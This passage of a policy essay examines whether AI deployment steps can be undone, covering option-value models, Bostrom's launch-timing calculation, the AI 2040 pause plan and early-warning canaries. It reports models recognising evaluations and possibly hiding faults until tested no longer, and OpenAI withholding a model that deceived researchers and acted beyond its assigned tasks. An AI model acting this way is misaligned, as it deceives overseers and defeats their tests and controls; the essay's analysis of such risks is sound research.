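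Governments can also try to make a mistake less harmful. For example, Gans suggests storing time-stamped digital records now so that people could later recognise forged history. In the example where AI is reversible and use reveals harm, cutting the possible damage from 4 to 2 would reduce the value of learning from 0.54 to 0.18. A well-prepared society therefore has less need to find out quickly whether AI is harmful. Gans also favours funding several different approaches to AI, because if the dominant one proves harmful, a neglected alternative may be too far behind to replace it.

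### What the models leave out

The models described here mostly compare average results, which don't show how bad the worst case is. In the worked example, immediate and irreversible full adoption is worth 0.38 on average but has a 20% chance of losing 5.7. Waiting for the laboratory leaves a 10% chance of losing 2.7. People who dislike large losses would therefore put the advantage of waiting at more than the 0.07 calculated above.

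These models don't fit extinction well. In Gans's model, people discover a harm and then act on what they have learned, which they can't do if the harm kills everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman measure all damage as lost output, and acknowledge that this may not hold for existential risk. They cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that the right choice in that case depends greatly on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much better off extra consumption can make them.

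Both models also have a single planner who decides for everyone. A country that waits while its rivals adopt gives up the benefits and may still suffer damage that crosses borders, though it can learn from their mistakes. The planner in Gans's model loses only one period's benefits by waiting. Delay can cause other losses, some of them permanent, which the next section discusses.

For transformative AI, the most serious omission in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is any effect of the technology on people's ability to reverse it. The model gives each sector a fixed chance of being stuck with the technology. In practice, that chance probably rises with every year of use, so uneventful years would reassure people while making them more dependent on the technology.

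AI could also interfere with learning by behaving well when it recognises a test, so that the laboratory finds harm less often. In the worked example, immediate adoption is better than waiting if the detection rate is below 37%. That conclusion is wrong if the rate is low because the AI is hiding something. The error arises because the model keeps the chance of harm at 20%, when evidence that a system behaves differently under test should raise that estimate. Above 25%, a society with no other way to learn should not adopt the system.

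## When is waiting the choice that cannot be undone?

Waiting for evidence about AI can also cause irreversible losses. About 170,000 people die every day, and better medicine might have saved many of them. A careful developer that stops may lose its lead to a less careful one. A ban meant to be temporary may become permanent.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the same difficulty in environmental law. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he proposes that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He adds that sometimes every choice risks irreversible harm. His *Paralyzing Principle* explains that a rule against taking any risk would forbid every choice, including doing nothing.

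Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time only runs forward. In the two more useful senses he identifies, a step is irreversible if it removes choices that people will want later or if it destroys something unique. Delay can cause both kinds of loss. People who die while society waits cannot be brought back, but society can still choose whether to build the technology unless it bans it permanently.

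When there is a permanent loss on each side, somebody still has to compare the sizes of the losses, because they may not be equal. Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of offshore oil drilling. Saving energy would avoid some of the drilling, and with it the risk of a catastrophic spill, without creating any appreciable risk of its own.

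### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Superintelligence roughly means AI that is better than the best people at everything. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to a risky heart operation, where other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will soon die anyway. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and leaves future generations for later work.

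His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance that it goes badly, building it raises life expectancy if

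(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If success brought the full 1,400 years but people valued each year 3% less than the one before, which Bostrom treats as a medium discount rate, his formula would give 44%.

In practice people can also build it later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

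(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 50%, this gives:

| Fall in the risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays are longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because people gain little by waiting if research hardly helps, and they soon have most of the benefit if it helps a lot.

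The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that lower rate, with the risk falling by 10% a year, it would be worth waiting until the risk fell to about 6%, rather than 19%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

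Bostrom also considers a version in which the rate of progress changes. Before the most capable systems exist, researchers can study only weaker ones. Afterward they can test the real system and use it to help with the research, so he expects a burst of rapid progress over the first year or so. For many settings, the best plan is then to reach the capability quickly, sometimes faster than would happen by default, and to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also run safety tests, they should launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails, instead of fixing a date in advance.

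This advice relies on the burst of progress, which is an assumption. The burst might be much smaller if the finished system recognised tests.

### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most to counting only people now alive. Counting future generations can reverse the result. Suppose humanity could otherwise last a million years. A ten-year delay would use up one part in 100,000 of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in 100,000. Bostrom notes that his own 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best when future generations are counted.

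Häggström also thinks the calculation leaves out what living people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he doubts the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the gap between 1% and 97% is so large that he could be wrong by a wide margin and still have a point.

A surgeon needs the patient's consent. For an AI launch, Häggström would require at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Delay raises the same problem, because the people who die during a pause may not have agreed to it. Still, most people could decide later after a pause, but not after a failed launch.

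Another objection is that the calculation would justify sacrificing most people for the sake of a few. In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. If 97% of 8 billion people were certain to die and the remaining 240 million would live for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years. That is better than 40, so the launch would pass the test. Bostrom accepts that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. But when he uses a figure from health economics for how quickly their value declines, the acceptable share of deaths falls only from 97% to 93%. The surgery comparison does not fit this case, because a patient accepts a risk of death for the chance of a longer life of her own.

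The calculation also gives no weight to control, except where losing it would make lives shorter or worse. Bostrom says the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. The calculation would count it as a success if people lived for centuries, healthy and comfortable, under an AI they could never correct.

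Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström sees this kind of caution as a way to avoid responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally. The paper establishes that delay has a large downside, which any case for delay has to include, but not that a 97% or 44% risk would be acceptable.

### Lost leads and permanent bans

A developer that is ahead could use up its lead by pausing to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so the pause would be short. A developer that loses its lead may be able to catch up again, but the loss becomes permanent if the first developer to reach superintelligence can stop everyone else from building it.

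A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause, but a longer pause is more likely to become permanent. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. The people who decide are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they have little to lose from waiting another decade. When the pause is due to end, they may extend it, and their successors may do the same. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would be the most likely to last, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere.

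An agreement between rivals could also collapse early, and the history of arms control suggests that this danger is at least as likely as permanence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

### A proposal to wait until 2040

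In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a plan for a much longer delay. The plan is a year-by-year scenario, meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the United States and China agree to put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare that the main danger the plan is meant to reduce is loss of control, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, loss of jobs and terrorism with biological weapons.

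Kokotajlo sets out the plan's four principles in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- Buy time by banning an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and make it faster and faster.
- Make companies publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability.
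- Keep the progress reversible. The United States would build new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without starting a war if the deal broke down.

Inspectors would track chips from the factories to monitored data centres. Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, reports on his blog Astral Codex Ten an estimate that the inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The two governments would raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level would do alignment research inside data centres they could not leave.

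Alexander also explains why the plan does not allow for a fifty-year delay. The agreement might collapse, a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might succeed, or better hardware might put dangerous AI within reach of an ordinary university. Pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes that AI could help prevent would also remain possible during the delay.

Although their dates differ, the 2040 plan and Bostrom's advice would both have developers build highly capable AI fairly quickly and then pause. The 2040 plan has the longer pause, but in its scenario expert-level AI cures many diseases during it. Bostrom accepts that a large fall in death rates would make longer delays worthwhile, so the two disagree more about how long alignment will take than about medicine. Kokotajlo thinks a pause of a few months would almost certainly be too short, partly because a capable system could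 hide its faults until it no longer needed to.

The plan's authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of catastrophe if they did. Governments may also be running out of time to adopt it. In the scenario, the deal comes after the 2028 presidential election, but in November 2026 the AI Futures Project said that an intelligence explosion now looked likely in 2027. Kokotajlo had already told Lawfare that the United States should probably regulate its own companies first, which he expects would make a deal with China easier.

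### Objections to the 2040 plan

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that a failed pause could be worse than none. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the pause deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without that growth would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day.

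The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this. But if the United States cheated, China would have to attack American data centres knowing that it would probably lose its own, along with much of its economy. Davidson doubts that leaders would do it, or that they would decide quickly enough. If the risk of catastrophe without a deal is 10%, a broken deal could raise it substantially, though a faster explosion would add little danger if catastrophe is almost certain anyway.

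In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn notes that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction. At one point in the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents simply bargain and threaten each other over a new training method. 1a3orn also thinks that China may see no need for a deal, and that governments could use the monitoring to read most of what people do with AI. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan, and that even an unstructured agreement would be better than the present situation.

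Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many other objections. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asks what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Anthropic's much later Mythos model safe. This is a good argument against stopping early but a weaker one against this plan, because researchers would have expert-level AI to study during the pause. Nate Soares, who favours a complete shutdown, expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers and go ahead anyway. Other critics do not expect superintelligence soon, and Mowshowitz agrees that they should oppose the plan, since its burdens would bring no benefit if they are right.

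### When an option to wait loses its value

Schubert and Garfinkel's *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) advises the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, to keep its options open when it is very uncertain. For example, making the movement openly political would be hard to reverse.

Some ways of pausing AI development can be easier to reverse than others. Forethought compares a pause that limits software while chip production grows with one that limits chips while software improves slowly. Davidson suspects that limiting software would produce AI that is easier to understand. He would still start by limiting chips, because people can build more later but will be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres once they have built them.

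The value of keeping an option open also depends on what later decision-makers will do with it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* discusses the argument that our descendants will know better than we do whether to settle space, and finds that people often give such arguments too much weight. The option is valuable if later generations are wise, but they may not use it if they are careless or cruel, which is when it would matter most. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, adds that if future people have worse values than we do, we may not want them to be able to reverse our choices.

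In the worked example from the previous section, waiting for a laboratory's results was worth 0.45 and adopting AI at once was worth 0.38, assuming that society would always obey a warning. If there is instead a probability q that society adopts AI despite a warning, waiting is worth 0.45 − 0.27q, so adopting at once is better when q is above about 26%.

Waiting can also remove the option to act later. MichaelA's Effective Altruism Forum post *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* questions the common argument that people should put off an irreversible action because they can always take it later. In the same example, if there is a chance e that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban, waiting is worth 0.45 × (1 − e), which is worse than adopting at once when e is above about 16%.

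### Conditions for delay, speed and stages

Irreversibility is a reason to delay a step when the step could permanently remove people's control, waiting would substantially reduce that risk, and the people in charge afterward are likely to act on what they have learned. They also need to be able to enforce the pause and end it. The case for delay is stronger if ordinary medicine improves in the meantime, or if we count the interests of future generations.

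Speed is the better choice when the risk is already low and the benefits would save many lives, or when a pause would give a lasting advantage to someone less careful. The choice is harder to judge when the risk is high and research cannot reduce it. People should often launch the AI anyway according to Bostrom's simplest calculation, but anyone who gives much weight to future generations or to human control would conclude that they should not launch it at all.

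A staged approach suits cases in which people can learn a lot from a system before they depend on it. It works only if they can still go back after each stage, so they have to pause before the step that removes their control. For AI companies, that step may come before full deployment, because a company can let a new system run most of its research before any customer has used it.

Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could compromise by agreeing now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Those who expect no such events would give up little by agreeing. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because developers have already rushed past many things once considered obvious red lines. Some of the events might also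 come too late, because many organisations might no longer be able to manage without AI by the time it had put a quarter of workers out of a job.

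## Can anyone tell in advance that a change is about to become irreversible?

An agreement to slow down after some event works only if the event comes while people can still act on it. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, thought that people usually learn what a technology does too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he observed that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but cannot yet foresee its effects. Once the effects are visible, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

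One of his cases was lead in petrol. Refiners added lead so that engines could run at higher compression, and carmakers then designed engines that needed it. When doctors began to worry about the effects of lead on children, governments could not ban leaded petrol overnight, because refineries and engines had to change together.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that stay easy to correct, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. They would then notice a mistake soon, could fix it cheaply and would not suffer much in the meantime. By this standard, a power station that takes two years to build is better than one that takes ten, because its planners find out sooner whether they needed it. The advice resembles the economists' case for keeping options open, but it requires less information. Gans's model requires a probability of harm, while Collingridge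 was writing for people who may not even be able to list the possible harms.

The dilemma probably oversimplifies, because knowledge usually grows and control usually shrinks gradually. People may therefore have some knowledge and some control for several years. The dilemma doesn't specify how long that period lasts, which is what a government would most want to know.

Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek raise a different objection in *Ethics from Within* (2019). They studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, and found that commenters were already revising their ideas of privacy when few people had tried the device. If a technology changes the values people use to judge it, the people with the best evidence about its effects may no longer see anything to correct.

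### Why a point of no return can pass unnoticed

Daniel Kokotajlo applied a similar idea to AI in a 2020 post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He thought this could come years before anyone deploys superhuman AI or the world economy speeds up.

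The gap exists because a response takes time. Suppose people will lose control of a country's power grid to AI in 2035, and that it takes four years to train enough engineers to run the grid without it. Training would have to start by 2031. That year, the AI may still obey every instruction and keep the power on. If measuring the engineers' skills took as long as it did for the Polish endoscopists, signs of decline from early 2031 would not be published until 2034.

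The date also depends on who might act. A government that can order the training has until 2031, but a trade union that needs three years to persuade the government has until 2028. Nobody can observe either date directly, because it depends on whether an attempt to reverse the change would have worked. People may pass the date without noticing, or wrongly conclude that they have passed it and stop trying, and stopping could itself make the change permanent.

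### How to look for a canary

Miners took canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcame the birds before it overcame people. Cremer and Whittlestone look for milestones in AI research that could give a similar warning. They wanted something more useful than surveys about when HLMI will arrive, which give dates but do not explain why experts disagree or what would change their minds. Their method starts from a particular change that people are worried about and has three steps:

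1. Ask experts what currently prevents the change, and turn each obstacle into a milestone. The questions should stay within each person's expertise. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines seem to lack.
2. Bring experts together to map the milestones. They draw an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B, and vote if they cannot agree.
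3. Pick out the milestones that have unusually many outgoing arrows, or that block the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

In their trial for HLMI, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts. Fourteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others in fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and animal cognition. The experts named 34 limitations of the AI methods of the time, ranging from grammar to common sense and conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the map themselves instead of convening a group, so its arrows are two people's hypotheses. Cremer and Whittlestone explain one part of the map in detail in their 2020 workshop paper:

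- Symbol-like representations → flexible memory
- Flexible memory → learning continually
- Flexible memory → learning from data that keeps changing
- Flexible memory → reinterpreting old data
- Flexible memory → planning when rewards come long after actions
- Flexible memory → reasoning by analogy

The first arrow is there because a system needs compact representations to store what it has seen. The others show what memory makes possible. For example, a system can reinterpret an old observation only if it can find and alter it. Flexible memory is a candidate because it has five outgoing arrows here.

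The 2021 paper names two more canaries. Variable-binding representations are abstract, reusable symbols that let a system keep track of which property belongs to which thing. Positing unobservables means using concepts for things that are not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions. The 2020 paper, which also drew on interviews with 25 experts, did not include unobservables among its canaries. The choice of canaries therefore depends a good deal on the judgment of the people who draw the maps.

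### What happened to the three candidates

Cremer and Whittlestone expected variable binding to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. The warning was too late for grammar, because OpenAI had published GPT-3, which wrote fluent and mostly grammatical English, in May 2020, a few months before Cremer and Whittlestone presented the canaries at a workshop.

Mathematics took longer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company's new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had taken 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

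Researchers found direct evidence of variable binding about three years before AI began solving open problems in large numbers. When a model reads about a green square and a blue circle, it has to keep "green" attached to the square. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt identified an internal labelling mechanism that does this, and found it in every sufficiently large model they examined from two families. Given this timing, binding may have led to mathematical ability. But the finding came months after the release of GPT-4, which was already far better at mathematics than GPT-3, and no one could tell from it how much further the ability would improve or how soon.

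Flexible memory is harder to judge. AI agents can now keep notes in files, look them up later and finish many tasks that would take a person several hours, but they are less dependable over longer periods. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and thought it was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model also chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task, and choosing good ones was another of the 34 milestones.

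Anyone relying on flexible memory as an early warning would have felt safe for too long. If notes in a file count as flexible memory, it arrived gradually, alongside the abilities it was meant to precede. If they do not count, AI came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work while flexible memory was still missing.

The most useful warning, though easy to dispute, was evidence that AI could posit things it couldn't observe, such as a person's beliefs. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's language models could pass tests that require inferring someone's false belief. Within weeks, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories in such tests made a model fail. The warning came about three years before the research agents of 2026, but experts could not agree on whether it was real.

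*Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. It found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. To recognise a trap, a system has to infer the hidden purpose of whoever set it.

One reason for this mixed record may be that training larger models on more text improved many abilities at once. A map of obstacles is most useful when researchers overcome them one at a time. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* argues that language models learn some abilities in sequence, with later ones depending on earlier ones. But that sequence runs from predicting short, common word sequences to predicting rarer ones, and these steps are very different from the milestones on the HLMI map.

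The trial was also only an illustration. A fair test would need a varied group of experts to draw the map, then benchmarks and regular forecasts for each canary, as Cremer and Whittlestone recommended.

Cremer and Whittlestone's other illustration, about voter manipulation, has held up better, since improvements in conversation did make chatbots more persuasive. They had expected narrow, near-term questions like this one to be easier than questions about HLMI. Even so, a canary for an ability does not necessarily predict the ability's effect on society, because a campaign still has to get voters to talk to the chatbot.

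### The doubts Cremer and Whittlestone raised themselves

Cremer and Whittlestone expected their maps to be uncertain. A poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several smaller ones, and a newly discovered arrow can show that a milestone thought unimportant is a canary. They still thought a map made by a group would be better than the private guesses researchers and officials would otherwise rely on.

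A sensible government would also accept some false alarms, because missing a major change is worse than preparing for one that never comes. This can justify acting on warnings that are probably wrong. If preparing prevents a loss 20 times as great as the burden of preparing, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is genuine exceeds 5%. The government might therefore act on 20 warnings and be right only once. But after preparing 19 times for nothing, officials might well ignore the twentieth warning.

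The search for warnings could also speed up AI development, since a list of what AI systems lack is also a to-do list for developers. Cremer and Whittlestone advise caution but think the benefits of public debate are likely to outweigh this risk. Their judgment is easier to accept for broad milestones like "flexible memory", which researchers were already pursuing, than for a detailed map that showed developers which obstacle to tackle first.

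They also acknowledged that reaching one milestone might lead to the others too quickly for anyone to respond. Data from 2026 suggest how quickly the time to respond can shrink.

### A sudden change in pace

Developers first train a language model to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of these figures for METR, finds that across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

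If loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text had been rising by about 2% a year and then began to rise by about 17% a year. A government that was tracking loss and thought it had three years to prepare would have had about five months at the new rate.

Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this backlog explains the change, progress may slow again once it is used up. Progress could get even faster if the cause is AI's own contribution to research. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement error. Mowshowitz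 (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text for the measurement.

Even an accurate loss curve would miss much of the progress in AI capability. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve scientific problems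 and write code.

Loss also combines many abilities into one number. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) argues that conceptual breakthroughs happen often during training but don't show up in the smooth overall loss curve. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he does not know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

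Outsiders also learned late that pretraining had sped up. The change began in February, but OpenAI, which had the clearest evidence of it, didn't publish the data until November. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to training that comes after pretraining.

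### Tests that models recognise

Testing finished models is more direct than watching loss, but the tests may not be hard enough. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they cannot rule one out if the model might also manage harder tasks.

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one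 AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently as a result, because it may have dismissed the possibility or acted the same way regardless. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped some substantive choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse in those cases, or by how much.

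If a model suspects that it is being tested, its overall rate of misbehaviour could be misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in five of 1,000 test runs, and considers the possibility of a test in 960 of the 1,000. The overall rate is 0.5%. If all five cases come from the other 40 runs, the rate there is 12.5%, or 25 times as high, and those runs may be the best guide to ordinary use. If misbehaviour is no more common in those 40 runs than in the rest, the overall rate is a much better guide. Developers therefore need to report the two groups separately.

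A model's ability to infer hidden intentions was meant to be a warning sign of more capable AI, but it also makes some other warning signs less reliable, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Developers can respond by making tests more realistic and by watching how systems behave in normal use. Organisations can also test themselves by regularly working without AI for a while. A model that recognises tests cannot easily hide that staff have forgotten how to do the work. This is close to Collingridge's advice, because the organisation does not have to predict its mistakes to check whether it can still correct them.

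### What citizens can add

Cremer and Whittlestone propose that canaries should prompt participatory technology assessments, so that the response is not left to experts. In these assessments, members of the public study a technology, discuss it with experts and recommend what to do. Citizens may know more than developers about how a technology works in daily life, and they have to live with its effects. Cremer and Whittlestone distinguish these assessments from consultations that use the public to legitimise a decision somebody has already made.

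The evidence that such exercises change policy is mixed. In April 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising abortion law, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum in May 2018. Public opinion was already moving that way, so the assembly may have done more to persuade politicians to hold the vote than to change its result. France's climate convention had less success. Its 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020, and the government weakened or dropped many of them, although President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on nearly all of them unfiltered. The members later rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

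Cremer and Whittlestone's main example of success is Taiwan, which has held open consultations on complex technology policy. One in 2015 helped shape the rules for Uber. In 2024 the government asked about 450 citizens to discuss online fraud, including advertisements with AI-made fakes of celebrities, and the legislature later required platforms to verify their advertisers. This is encouraging, but people could already see the fraudulent advertisements, so it is weaker evidence that an assembly could persuade a government to act on a harm that experts expect but that hasn't happened yet.

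Assemblies also take time. In Ireland, about 18 months passed between the first session on abortion and the referendum. That would be fast enough if a warning came three years ahead, but not if it came five months ahead. An assembly could meet before any canary appears, and decide which changes people would not accept as permanent and what should happen if one seems close. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that citizens could help choose the concerns that experts then map, which also doesn't require a warning.

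## What do laws and AI companies do about steps that cannot be undone?

Rules on advanced AI can apply before a company releases a model, while people use it, or after it has caused harm. A rule that applies after the harm comes too late to prevent a step that nobody can undo. A few existing rules single out irreversible harm, but most treat it like any other harm.

### Before release: the European Code of Practice

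The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Because the Act gives little detail, the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code that sets out one way to comply. They published the part on safety, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. The chairs describe the Code as voluntary in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Meta declined to sign it, so it must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

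Companies that sign the Code must always assess the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They must also look for other risks and consider, among other features, whether the harm would be "difficult or impossible to reverse". The Code explains this as "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", which is close to the idea of practical irreversibility.

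Irreversibility therefore affects which risks a company looks for, but it has no fixed effect on the decision to release. The company sorts its model into tiers, mainly by capability, and decides for itself what risk is acceptable. The Code requires a safety margin, which the company may widen for permanent harm but doesn't have to. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". Recall is a reasonable alternative to holding a model back if the model runs on the company's own servers, but not if its weights are public.

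The timetable has the same weakness. A company must give its safety report to the Commission's AI Office by the day it releases the model. If the office agrees, the company can send its main reasons at once and the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials who read the test results three weeks after release could still demand changes to a hosted model, but people would already have had three weeks to copy an open-weight one.

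AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out another gap. The Act covers only models that companies place on the EU market, so the Code leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research. People could lose control of such a model before any release.

### Company frameworks and the model OpenAI held back

Leading AI companies also have written policies on when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is unusually direct about irreversibility. Under it, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", among other conditions. In the same version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and decided to handle it through other policies. The European Code, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that companies must always assess.

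On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

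This is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable product. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month, and by November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Holding a model back is also easy to reverse, so OpenAI could release it later if the decision proved wrong. The decision concerned release to customers, which is separate from how a company uses a model internally.

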